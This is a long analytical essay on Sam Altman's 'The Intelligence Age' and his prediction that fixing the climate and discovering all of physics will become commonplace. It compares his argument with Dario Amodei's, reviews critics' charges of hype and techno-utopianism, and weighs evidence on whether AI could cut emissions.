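# Sam Altman's claim that fixing the climate and discovering all of physics will become commonplace

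## What Altman wrote and the argument behind it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), on his website on 23 September 2024. He predicts that AI will bring an era of great prosperity, which he calls the Intelligence Age, and that achievements such as fixing the climate and discovering all of physics will eventually become commonplace. OpenAI, an American company, launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the post *Reflections*, Altman (2025) recalled that he and his colleagues started the company because they believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible. AGI is roughly a system that can tackle problems at human level in many fields. When the essay came out, OpenAI had just released a new model, o1, and was raising more than $6 billion from investors, which made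 some readers wonder about the essay's purpose.

### The sentence

Near the end of the essay, Altman predicts that "astounding triumphs" will "eventually become commonplace", although this "will happen incrementally". His three examples are "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics". The lawyer Ralph Losey, in *Can AI Really Save the Future?*, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, both quote the full sentence accurately. VentureBeat quoted the three examples on the day of publication, but left out "incrementally" and "eventually" and changed the last example to "the discovery of all physics".

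"Commonplace" must mean that triumphs of this size will become ordinary, since all of physics can be discovered only once. Altman's later essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) supports this reading, describing a process in which "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". This reading is also more ambitious than the literal one, because it means Altman is predicting a steady supply of such feats, with the three he names as examples.

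Two qualifiers affect how the claim can be tested. "Incrementally" rules out a sudden transformation, and "eventually" removes any deadline, so a warming planet in 2026, or in 2040, does not refute the prediction. Evidence can still bear on whether the route Altman describes leads to the results he expects.

### The argument, step by step

Altman begins by arguing that people can do far more than their ancestors could because they inherit knowledge, tools and institutions that no single person could have produced, not because of genetic change. In this sense, he writes, "society itself is a form of advanced intelligence". He compares this inheritance to scaffolding and expects AI to add struts to it that people could not have worked out alone. The first gains he describes are modest: a team of virtual experts for each person, tutors for children in any subject and language, and assistants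 that coordinate medical care. Even Losey, who is sceptical about much of the rest, accepts the tutors and experts.

Altman's reason for thinking that AI can do more than this is that "deep learning worked". Deep learning means training neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple adjustable units, on large amounts of data. Altman adds that the method "got predictably better with scale", meaning that models improve with more computing power and data. People then put more and more resources into it. He also makes the stronger claim that the method can learn any body of data, or really the underlying rules that produce the data. This is presumably the link between a chatbot and physics, since a law of nature is a rule that produces observations.

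The essay gives no figures for any of this. Altman supplied some in February 2025, in a post titled *Three Observations*. The first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion buys one step of intelligence, the next step of the same size requires raising it to $100 billion. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. The third is that the economic and social value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially.

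The argument depends mostly on that last observation. If each step costs ten times as much as the one before, the return on investment does not fall only if each step is also worth at least ten times as much. Altman supports the falling cost with the price per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He offers no measurement of the rising value, though it leads him to say he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

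Altman then moves from scaling to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He thinks it could arrive "in a few thousand days". He expects AI systems to eventually help build their own successors and speed up science in every field.

The last step in Altman's argument combines intelligence with energy. He writes that "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" will give people "the ability to generate great ideas, and the ability to make them happen". He expects this to bring so much prosperity that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now".

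The essay's argument is weakest on how ideas would be carried out. That takes energy, but it also takes laboratories, materials, permits and the agreement of other people, and Altman does not explain how abundant energy would supply those. He was more careful in a July 2022 post about Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is an investor and which aims to sell clean electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. He argued that power at that price would make it practical to capture carbon efficiently. But he added that even if the science succeeded, Helion would still have to engineer machines that do not break, build a factory and a supply chain, and work with power grids and governments around the world. A similar list would apply to each of the three triumphs he predicted in 2024.

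### Conditions and concessions

Altman presents the outcome as conditional. He writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will" ("compute" means computing power). He warns that unless people build enough chips and power plants, AI will be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and "mostly a tool for rich people". Siegler took this passage to be the real point of the essay, a request for government help with the infrastructure, made just before the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate.

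On 23 September 2025, a year to the day after the essay, Altman turned the request into a plan. He announced in *Abundant Intelligence* that OpenAI wanted a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He argued that AI might be able to use ten gigawatts of computing power either to work out how to cure cancer or to tutor every student on earth, and that if compute were scarce, people would have to choose between the two.

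Altman also expects AI to cause a significant change in labour markets, "good and bad", but he thinks most jobs will change more slowly than most people believe and has no fear that people will run out of things to do. He gives the example of the lamplighter, whose trade nobody now misses and who would find today's prosperity unimaginable. He concedes that prosperity does not necessarily make people happy, since "there are plenty of miserable rich people". He says little about the dangers of the technology itself. He writes that it "will not be an entirely positive story", but that the benefits are so large that people owe it to themselves to find a way past the risks.

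### The timetable

Altman gives different timeframes for different predictions in the essay. He writes that things that would have seemed like magic to earlier generations will become possible "in the next couple of decades", so by about 2044, and that superintelligence may come in a few thousand days. For triumphs such as fixing the climate and discovering all of physics, he says only that they will "eventually" become commonplace.

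Newspapers focused on the phrase "a few thousand days". Morris (2024) used it in a headline the next morning, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Counting from 23 September 2024, the 2,000th day falls in March 2030 and the 3,000th in December 2032. About 800 days had passed by early December 2026, two-fifths of the way to the first date and a little over a quarter of the way to the second. But neither date is a deadline. Siegler pointed out that "a few thousand" could cover anything short of 10,000 days, which runs to February 2052, and Altman himself acknowledged that "it may take longer".

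### Amodei's stronger version

The best case for a prediction of this kind came from a competitor, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he assumed the arrival of what he calls powerful AI and asked what the following five to ten years would bring. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on a task for hours or weeks, and run in millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could exist as early as 2026.

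Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Which is closer to the truth depends on the task, and he uses the economic concept of marginal returns to distinguish between tasks. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once the planes run out, more pilots hardly help, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes to assess the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else is in short supply.

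He lists five other factors. Things in the outside world take time: cells have to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Data may be missing. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than a person with a computer can today. Laws, habits and governments restrict what people may do. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible. To see how such a bottleneck works, suppose a project takes ten years, four of thinking and six of waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast thinking would cut it to six years, and more intelligence could not shorten it further.

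Amodei remains optimistic because he expects the bottlenecks to limit intelligence only at first. Over time, he thinks, it will get around more and more of them, though never around physical law. A clever enough researcher can sometimes redesign the experiment to shorten the six years too, or build the instrument that collects the missing data.

He gives reasons for his main example, biology. A small number of discoveries have driven much of its progress, and the same few people often made them, which suggests that skill was scarce. Many could have come earlier. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. From this he guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because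 experiments and hardware take time no matter who designs them.

Amodei argues his version better than Altman does, but he also claims less. The same test gives different results for Altman's examples. Amodei says particle physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He finds it unclear whether they "would do drastically better if they were superintelligent", except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He is more hopeful about the climate, where he expects AI to improve carbon removal and clean energy and make mitigation much cheaper, though he notes that technology is not the only obstacle. He makes no forecast about space colonies, and he lists space exploration among the themes that give writing about AI a "sci-fi" tone and lead people to take it less seriously.

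### How Altman restated the claim

Altman next made a stronger claim in *Reflections* in January 2025: "With superintelligence, we can do anything else." *The Gentle Singularity*, published five months later, is more guarded in places. In it, Altman expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and says that with both "(and good governance)" people can "theoretically" have anything else. The corresponding sentence from 2024 has neither qualification.

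The examples changed as well. Looking ahead to 2035, he writes that "maybe we will go from solving high-energy physics one year" to beginning space colonisation the next. He now names one branch of physics instead of all of it, and the start of space colonisation instead of a colony. He leaves out the climate. He also adds a date, but qualifies the prediction with "maybe".

Altman also explained part of how ideas could be carried out. If manufacturers built the first million humanoid robots in the old way, those robots might then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. The pace would no longer depend on human labour. This was conjecture in 2025, when no such robots existed. A nearer forecast in the same essay, that 2026 would likely bring AI systems able to "figure out novel insights", came true. In late November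 and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026).

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI used the essay's title for a new section of its website, OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, which offers "perspectives on the intelligence age and the next economy". Posts titled "The eternal complement" and "The future of the firm" followed in October. OpenAI's use of the phrase had shifted somewhat from climate and physics towards economics.

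That autumn, Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Around the end of October, he argued on a podcast against building a single superintelligence, Michael Parekh reported in *AI* (2026).

The fullest restatement came on 6 December 2026, on the podcast of the investment firm a16z, where he said the world was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human comprehension and control. According to 凤凰网's translation of the interview, he said the next generation of models will let people invent what nobody could invent before. These inventions could range from a video game to a space elevator or nanobots, and he said the order in which they will come is very hard to predict. He added a condition that is missing from the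 2024 essay, that the models will need vast computing power and some loop that feeds data back to them, which is close to Amodei's point about missing data.

In 2024, the danger Altman described most fully was a shortage of chips and power. Now he also doubted that developers could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI raises its own intelligence without human help, and be sure that nothing would go wrong for people. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman wants governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Altman, who called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", admitted he found this conclusion hard to accept.

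## Why critics call the essay techno-utopian

A techno-utopian believes that technology will by itself bring about an ideal or near-ideal society. Mostly critics use the term. Altman comes close to predicting a near-ideal society, since he expects a future "so bright that no one can do it justice". The "by itself" part fits him less well, because he also asks for "human will" and admits the story will not be entirely positive.

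Critics who call the essay techno-utopian, or something similar, make three separate complaints. They say that Altman gives too little reason to believe his forecasts, that the essay serves his business interests, and that it leaves out politics and human conflict. Financial accounts and funding announcements can show that Altman stands to gain, and a careful reading can show what he left out, but neither can show that his predictions are false. To show that, critics need facts about AI and the problems he expects it to solve.

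### Whether the forecasts have grounds

Two days after the essay appeared, Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) described his answers as "long on enthusiasm but short on specifics". It reported that many technical experts thought OpenAI's approach would not be enough without other kinds of machine learning, and that some on Wall Street doubted profits would come soon enough to support AI companies' valuations. Many everyday users, it said, were still trying to work out what the fuss was about. Axios also objected that promoters had made similar forecasts about steam power, electricity, cars and the internet, which all changed the world without solving its stubborn problems.

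David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, made a harsher version of the historical argument in The Atlantic on 4 October. In *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, Karpf (2024) calls the essay "textbook Silicon Valley mythmaking", a kind of story in which the hard technical problems are basically solved and competition will take care of the details. His earlier examples are the dot-com boom, nanotechnology, cryptocurrency and robotics. He also thought that AI had not noticeably improved for most people since GPT-4, and he wanted the public to judge it by its results instead of its supposed potential.

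This history is a reason for caution, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Karpf's. Promoters have often been right that a technology would matter but wrong about the social problems it would end. The internet, for example, transformed commerce even though many dot-com companies failed.

In *The Conversation*, Hallam Stevens argued that systems that learn patterns from data cannot solve some problems, which contradicts Altman's claim that deep learning can learn the rules behind any data. Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, went further in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025), arguing that language models only recombine the texts people feed them and have neither understanding nor knowledge.

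Karpf proposed results as the test, and the results since then contradict his claim of a plateau. They also count heavily against the view that such systems cannot do deep intellectual work. Models once dismissed as "stochastic parrots" have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out, and have helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most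 famous problem* (2026).

But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a mathematician can state a conjecture exactly and a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody can state "fix the climate" that precisely, and a physicist may have to wait years for an experiment. The proofs also do not show whether scaling alone was enough, which the experts in Axios's account doubted. Altman's confidence in the method now looks much better founded than his critics allowed in 2024, but he still has not explained how the method would lead to the three triumphs.

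### What "eventually" and "incrementally" do

Altman can reply that he never promised the triumphs soon or all at once. Many readers would not have known this, because several retellings dropped the words "eventually" or "incrementally". Karpf left out both, writing that Altman expects "his technology will fix the climate", establish colonies and discover all of physics. A blog post, *Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong*, starts its quotation at "Astounding triumphs", so it keeps "eventually" but loses "incrementally", which comes in the opening clause. A Chinese translation, Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文*, keeps both words but changes discovering all of physics to revealing the mysteries of physics, a much smaller achievement.

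Some readers changed the timing in other ways. Losey applied "the next couple of decades", a phrase from the essay's opening, to every prediction, which gives the triumphs a deadline of 2044 that Altman never set. Morris quoted Altman as writing "It is possible that we will have superintelligence". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) dropped "It is possible" and reported him as stating that the world "will have" it, though it added that he allowed for some delay.

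The shortened versions of the claim make Altman easier to mock than his own words do, but his full wording gives no date, so the prediction can never fail. Losey joked that nobody would remember the predictions if they had not come true by 2044. Siegler noted that the vague timelines reduce the risk of under-delivering.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops a theory of "deep hype", in which promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so it can keep attracting money and attention for much longer than ordinary product hype, which rises quickly and often ends in disappointment.

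The paper is theoretical and draws on statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts the uncertainties around AGI into nine kinds. Four concern the technology: what the term means, what AGI would be used for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. The paper cites Altman's essay under timing, listing "a few thousand days" alongside other forecasts, such as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

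The idea of deep hype fits Altman's three triumphs even better than it fits superintelligence, because he gave a rough timescale for superintelligence. But Belsunces Gonçalves does not test any of the forecasts, and first describes the feasibility of AGI as strongly controversial but later treats AGI as "not technically feasible" without showing why. A distant horizon also does not make a forecast dishonest or wrong. Someone who says that doctors will eventually cure most cancers gives no date, but may well be right.

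### Who gains from the forecast

Axios reported that OpenAI was close to completing an investment round that would value it at roughly $150 billion, and wrote that this gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. In the week of Karpf's article, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Karpf added that the company reportedly spent $7 billion a year, far more than it brought in. At that rate the new money would last about eleven months. He concluded that OpenAI's main product was stories, and that these stories keep regulators and ordinary people on the sidelines while entrepreneurs and investors "build empires".

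Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI went on to raise up to $40 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly double its valuation six months earlier. Critics were still suspicious in April 2026, when Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described many of Altman's statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than thoughtful remarks about the future, and gave *The Gentle Singularity* as its example.

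Altman stood to gain from what he wrote, but someone with a stake in a claim can still be right. A drug company gains when people believe its drug works, and sometimes trials show that it does. Altman's job gave him a motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to ask for independent evidence. That evidence was hard to get because his job also let him see models early, when outsiders could not examine them. Axios paraphrased his message to technical readers as a request to trust him because he was seeing things they would not believe. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that his confidence in deep learning, at least, did not come only from the need to raise money.

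Siegler accepted that the essay was self-serving but partly defended it. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify the risk of over-promising and under-delivering, and he preferred Altman's call for governments to build over the European Union's approach. Losey (2024) also acknowledged that the essay might come across as a sales pitch, but found "more depth to it". Siegler's defence shows at most that the promise may be worth making, not that it is true. He also does not address who pays if the promise fails. Investors choose their own risks, but governments that provide power and infrastructure because of such a promise would be spending public money.

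Emilio Barkett, of Columbia University, considers the commercial explanation correct but incomplete. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two texts, Altman's essay of about 1,000 words and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. The method is close reading combined with critical discourse analysis, the study of how wording supports power and authority. Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

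- The writer distances himself from prophecy or hype, and then makes sweeping predictions anyway.
- He presents advanced AI as the next stage of history. Altman's sequence from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age, for example, makes the decisions of particular companies look like a path that was always there.
- He admits risks, but the admission never narrows the forecast.
- He makes his company seem necessary to the future without mentioning its competitors, revenue or investors.

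Barkett argues that two rival companies had good reason to sound different, so the similarity between their essays must come partly from the position they share. On this view, besides pleasing investors, the essays help establish the companies' authority to define the future.

Two texts are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity, and offers no comparison with a company in a different position. Barkett is also wrong to call the passage about "extremely high-stakes challenges" Altman's "single concession to risk", because Altman also warns of wars over AI, of AI becoming a technology mostly for the rich and of disruption to labour markets. Barkett examines only the rhetoric and makes clear that the paper does not try to prove either man's predictions false.

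Barkett also draws on research into technological expectations that partly supports Altman's case. According to that research, promising a technology can attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. A forecast by someone with a stake in the outcome can therefore help to get data centres built and better models trained, but it cannot change the laws of physics.

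### What the essay leaves out

Steven Levy argued in WIRED that human behaviour would remain a problem even if machines could design almost anything. People would still have to agree on what to build, who should pay and who should benefit, and they quarrel over these things in rich and poor countries alike. Axios compared the essay with the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and read both as predicting enough prosperity to "sweep away all humanity's social and political problems".

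The label "techno-utopian" overstates what Altman wrote, since he mentions miserable rich people and the possibility of war. But he responds to the political problem of conflict over scarce AI with a technical solution, building more of it. He does not discuss who would own the systems or how governments might share out the gains.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge tried to measure how common this habit is among AI executives and investors. The doctrine is Pérez-Urbina's name for an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. The study covers 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of seven prominent figures. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a utopian future, presenting technology as the engine of progress, or proposing a remedy that is not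 mainly technological. The more important labels count double, and the totals are per thousand words so that long and short texts can be compared.

Each text gets two scores, based on its total for the doctrine (P) and its total against it (A). Adherence is P − A. Balance is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, and ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. In the paper's example, a text with P = 10 and A = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of about 0.33.

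*The Intelligence Age* came out among the texts most strongly in favour of the doctrine, along with Andreessen's manifesto. Altman's July 2024 newspaper article on who will control AI was only moderately in favour. Pérez-Urbina found that ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. The section on this combination, "AI-Driven Utopia", uses Altman's essay as its example. Thirteen texts acknowledged risks, and each then managed, justified or resolved a concern in a way that favoured technology.

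The artist Ben Grosser had made a similar observation without any scoring. In *The Intelligence Age*, Grosser (2024) blacked out most of a printout of the essay, leaving mainly words about growth, such as "dramatically more" and "and much more".

Pérez-Urbina's scores describe rhetoric, and the paper presents them as rough guides, not as measures of what anyone believes. They cannot test a forecast, because a sentence promising prosperity scores the same whether or not the prosperity arrives. Refuting a concern also counts in favour of the doctrine, even if the refutation is correct. The close reading also misquotes Altman as promising shared prosperity "to an unimaginable degree today", and treats the contrast between "today" and "the future" as significant. Altman wrote "to a degree that seems unimaginable today", so "today" refers to what people can imagine, not to when they will be prosperous.

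Barkett finds the same structure in Amodei's essay as in Altman's, but Pérez-Urbina classes Amodei's as "Benign Techno-Optimism", which combines great hopes with serious counterarguments and remedies that do not depend on technology. Pérez-Urbina's distinction is more useful on politics, because Amodei counts political obstacles among his bottlenecks and readers can check his forecasts against them. Altman's essay is much shorter, but that explains only some of the difference, since he had space for the example of the lamplighter.

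Rehak does not discuss Altman's essay, but he explains why such an omission matters. An AI system can find the best solution only after someone has decided what counts as best, and for social problems that decision is political. His example is world hunger, where the options might include cancelling debts, changing trade treaties, redistributing food or sharing technology, and each would cost different people different amounts. AI could calculate the results of each option, but people would still have to choose between them. Rehak therefore considers it circular to expect AI to produce an "apolitical" solution, since the political agreement has to come first. His argument does not depend on his low opinion of language models, so the proofs of 2026 do not refute it. James Temple made a related case about the climate.

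The best reply is that technology can reduce some political conflicts. If clean power costs less than coal, a government has to persuade fewer people and ask less of them. This works when the conflict is mainly about cost, but helps much less when people want incompatible things or when a group that would lose from the solution can block it.

Events since 2024 have weakened this complaint the least of the three, and Altman has moved closer to it in his later remarks on good governance and limits to AI.

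## Whether AI can fix the climate or establish a space colony

Altman argues as though ideas and energy were the scarce resources. His critics on climate think that construction, money and political agreement are scarcer, and that AI does little to supply them. Part of the dispute is about what "fixing the climate" means, which Altman does not say.

### What would count as a fix

In the modest sense, fixing the climate means ending net emissions, so that people add no more carbon dioxide (CO2) to the air than they take out. Warming depends mainly on the total CO2 emitted over time, so reaching net zero would roughly stop further warming but would not cool the planet. In the more ambitious sense, it also means removing CO2 that people emitted in the past. Even that would leave some damage in place. John Sterman, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says in MIT Sloan's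 *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) that "Greenland and Antarctica aren't going to magically re-freeze".

The world is not close to fixing the climate or establishing a space colony. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projected that fossil emissions would fall 0.4% that year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, because of solar and wind power and the Iran conflict. But it projected that total CO2 emissions, which include those from deforestation, would rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. It also found that clean energy was not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline.

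### How AI could help

At MIT in May 2024, four months before the essay, Altman said that using even 1% of the world's electricity to train powerful AI would be "a massive win" if the AI helped people find carbon-free energy or capture carbon better, according to Eastwood's *Sam Altman believes AI will change the world (and everything else)*. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and roughly a third of that went to AI-focused centres, according to Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence in En-ROADS*, which draws on the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA expects data centres to use about 3% by 2030, half of it for AI. On that forecast, AI would pass Altman's 1% by 2030, though his figure covered only training.

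Altman has invested more heavily in nuclear fusion than in any other energy source. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. Popular Science reported that he put $375 million of his own money into the fusion company Helion in 2021. Reuters' *Davos 2024* (2024) reported that in January 2024 he named fusion, or cheaper solar power and storage, as the way to power future AI, and said "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough".

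Cheap energy would matter most for carbon removal. Current designs for capture plants use roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and electricity to pull a tonne of CO2 from the air. At Helion's target price of one cent per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost $20. Removing as much CO2 as the world will emit in 2026 would then take about $870 billion worth of energy, a large but not impossible sum for the whole world. That is about 87,000 terawatt-hours, more than two and a half times all the electricity people now use in a year, and both the power stations and the capture plants would have to be built.

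AI may also find new materials. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google DeepMind's GNoME, which identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might improve batteries or solar panels. Chemists still have to make these materials and find out which ones work.

Andrew Beebe, an investor, argues in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) that people who work on climate technology should embrace AI. He acknowledges that Google's emissions in 2024 were more than 50% higher than five years earlier, and that the company is working with a developer on a gas plant of nearly a gigawatt for a data centre campus in Texas. As one example of AI's benefits, he cites a 17-week trial in which Google tested a system for reducing contrails, the heat-trapping trails of ice behind aircraft, on 2,400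 transatlantic flights. This is a good example for the optimists, because an airline can change a flight path without buying a new aircraft. Better information may be what is missing in that case, but it is much less clear that it is what is missing in replacing a steel mill.

### Temple's objection

Temple (2024) replied to Altman in MIT Technology Review five days after the essay appeared. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI might make fusion power work, but said this would still be far from enough to fix the climate. Nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries are already enough to clean up the power sector, he wrote, yet fossil fuels still generated 60% of US electricity. He blamed sunk investment, obstacles to development and inertia. Companies and households have spent trillions of dollars on power plants, factories, boilers and cars that burn fossil fuels, and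 few of them will scrap equipment that still works. Stricter laws and new wind farms also meet opposition from people whose money, views or traditions they threaten.

Sunk investment can keep old coal plants open even when AI makes clean power cheaper. Suppose a new solar farm with batteries has to charge 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to repay its builders, while an old coal plant needs only 3 cents to cover fuel and upkeep because its owners paid for construction long ago. If AI had cut the price of the new power from 8 cents to 5, that would have prevented some new coal plants but closed none of the old ones.

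The same example shows how cheaper technology could displace coal. At 2 cents, the solar farm would undercut the coal plant's running costs, and the owners would lose money by keeping the plant open. Helion's one cent would undercut those costs easily. Temple concedes that cheaper alternatives "make hard choices more politically palatable", and the Global Carbon Project's figures are evidence for this. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, in large part because prices fell.

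Temple's claim about existing technology also covers only the power sector, and he acknowledges that clean fertiliser and clean flight remain hard technical problems. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net zero by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The IEA lowered this to about 35% in 2023, but that is still a large share of the cuts that depends on better ideas.

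But even a very cheap new source of power may cut emissions less than expected. Sterman used En-ROADS, a climate simulator developed by Climate Interactive and MIT Sloan, to test a scenario in which AI halved the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and displaced many coal and gas plants, but it also displaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built. Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* that the climate benefit was negligible. This shows that making a clean source cheaper does not necessarily lower emissions much. It does not rule out a larger benefit from a fusion breakthrough, because electricity at one cent would be a much bigger change than halving the cost of nuclear power.

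The AI industry's own experience supports Temple. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and have the best AI models to advise them, but money and intelligence have not been enough for them to build quickly. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, describes companies competing for grid connections, chips and gas turbines, while applications strain planning systems and some communities oppose data centres. Some American developers have turned to on-site gas generators because the grid is too slow. Robots might one day ease the shortage of equipment and labour, as Altman hopes, but they would not end local opposition.

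### How much AI might save

Most estimates of AI's effect on emissions cover only what today's AI could do. They leave out the breakthroughs Altman is counting on, so they can't be used to determine what a superintelligence might do.

In April 2025, IEA's *AI and climate change* estimated that existing AI applications could cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. Better control of heating and cooling, for example, can save around 10% of the energy a building uses for them. The 1.4 billion tonnes would be around 5% of energy-related emissions in that year, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), and four times what the IEA expected data centres to emit in its main scenario. But the IEA saw no momentum towards such adoption and warned that the effect could be "marginal" without it. Its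 analysts concluded in RiEnergia that people had overstated both the fear that AI would greatly accelerate climate change and the hope that AI alone would solve it.

Stern and colleagues reached a higher figure in their peer-reviewed paper. They estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. That is 12% to 20% of the 27.2 billion tonnes emitted in 2023 by the three sectors they studied. For each sector, they rated how affordable, attractive and accessible the cleaner option would be with and without AI, then converted the ratings into market shares based on past adoption of similar technologies.

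| Sector | Estimated cut by 2035 (billion tonnes a year) | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Get up to 20% more output from solar and wind through better management of the grid |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Make alternative proteins tastier and, in the higher case, as cheap as meat and dairy |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | Get people to share vehicles, and make electric ones cheaper and easier to charge |

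Nearly all of the difference between the low and high totals comes from food. In the high case, more than half of the saving depends on alternative proteins taking 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, against 8% to 14% without AI. Better recipes might help, but people would also have to change what they eat within a decade. *Data concerns undermine AI applications for climate* describes the range as belonging to "optimistic deployment scenarios", which seems fair. Stern and colleagues left out several factors that could increase the savings, including progress in AI and better policymaking.

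They also did not count any help that AI gives to polluters. A study published in the same journal in August 2026 did, using a model of the world economy in which AI makes both fossil fuels and renewables more productive. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that, of the study's 64 scenarios, emissions fell only in those where AI did not make fossil fuels more productive. In the others, AI added emissions equal to roughly 1% to 5% of the energy sector's 2024 total. Roberts' *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (2026) puts the increase at up to 1.8 billion tonnes a year.

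Holly and Will Alpine, who co-wrote the paper, left Microsoft and founded a campaign against such uses of AI, so they have a cause to promote, just as Beebe has investments. The more important limit is that the paper's model leaves out breakthroughs in fusion or long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised on the paper, told Axios he did not know how anyone could model them. The result still undermines the assumption that a more capable AI will naturally favour clean energy, since an oil company can use it to find more oil.

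### Growth and the rebound effect

Efficiency and growth can also raise emissions by making people consume more, which economists call the rebound effect. It can be direct. The IEA says the energy needed for each AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year recently, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, because more people used AI and gave it more demanding work. The effect can also be indirect, when people spend the money they save on something else. Sterman's example is a family that saves thousands of dollars a year with an electric car and spends the savings on a trip to Disney World, which may emit more than the car avoided.

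*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) estimates that AI and data centres will directly add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. Economic growth from AI could add more. If AI eventually raises world output by 25% and governments adopt no new climate policy, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

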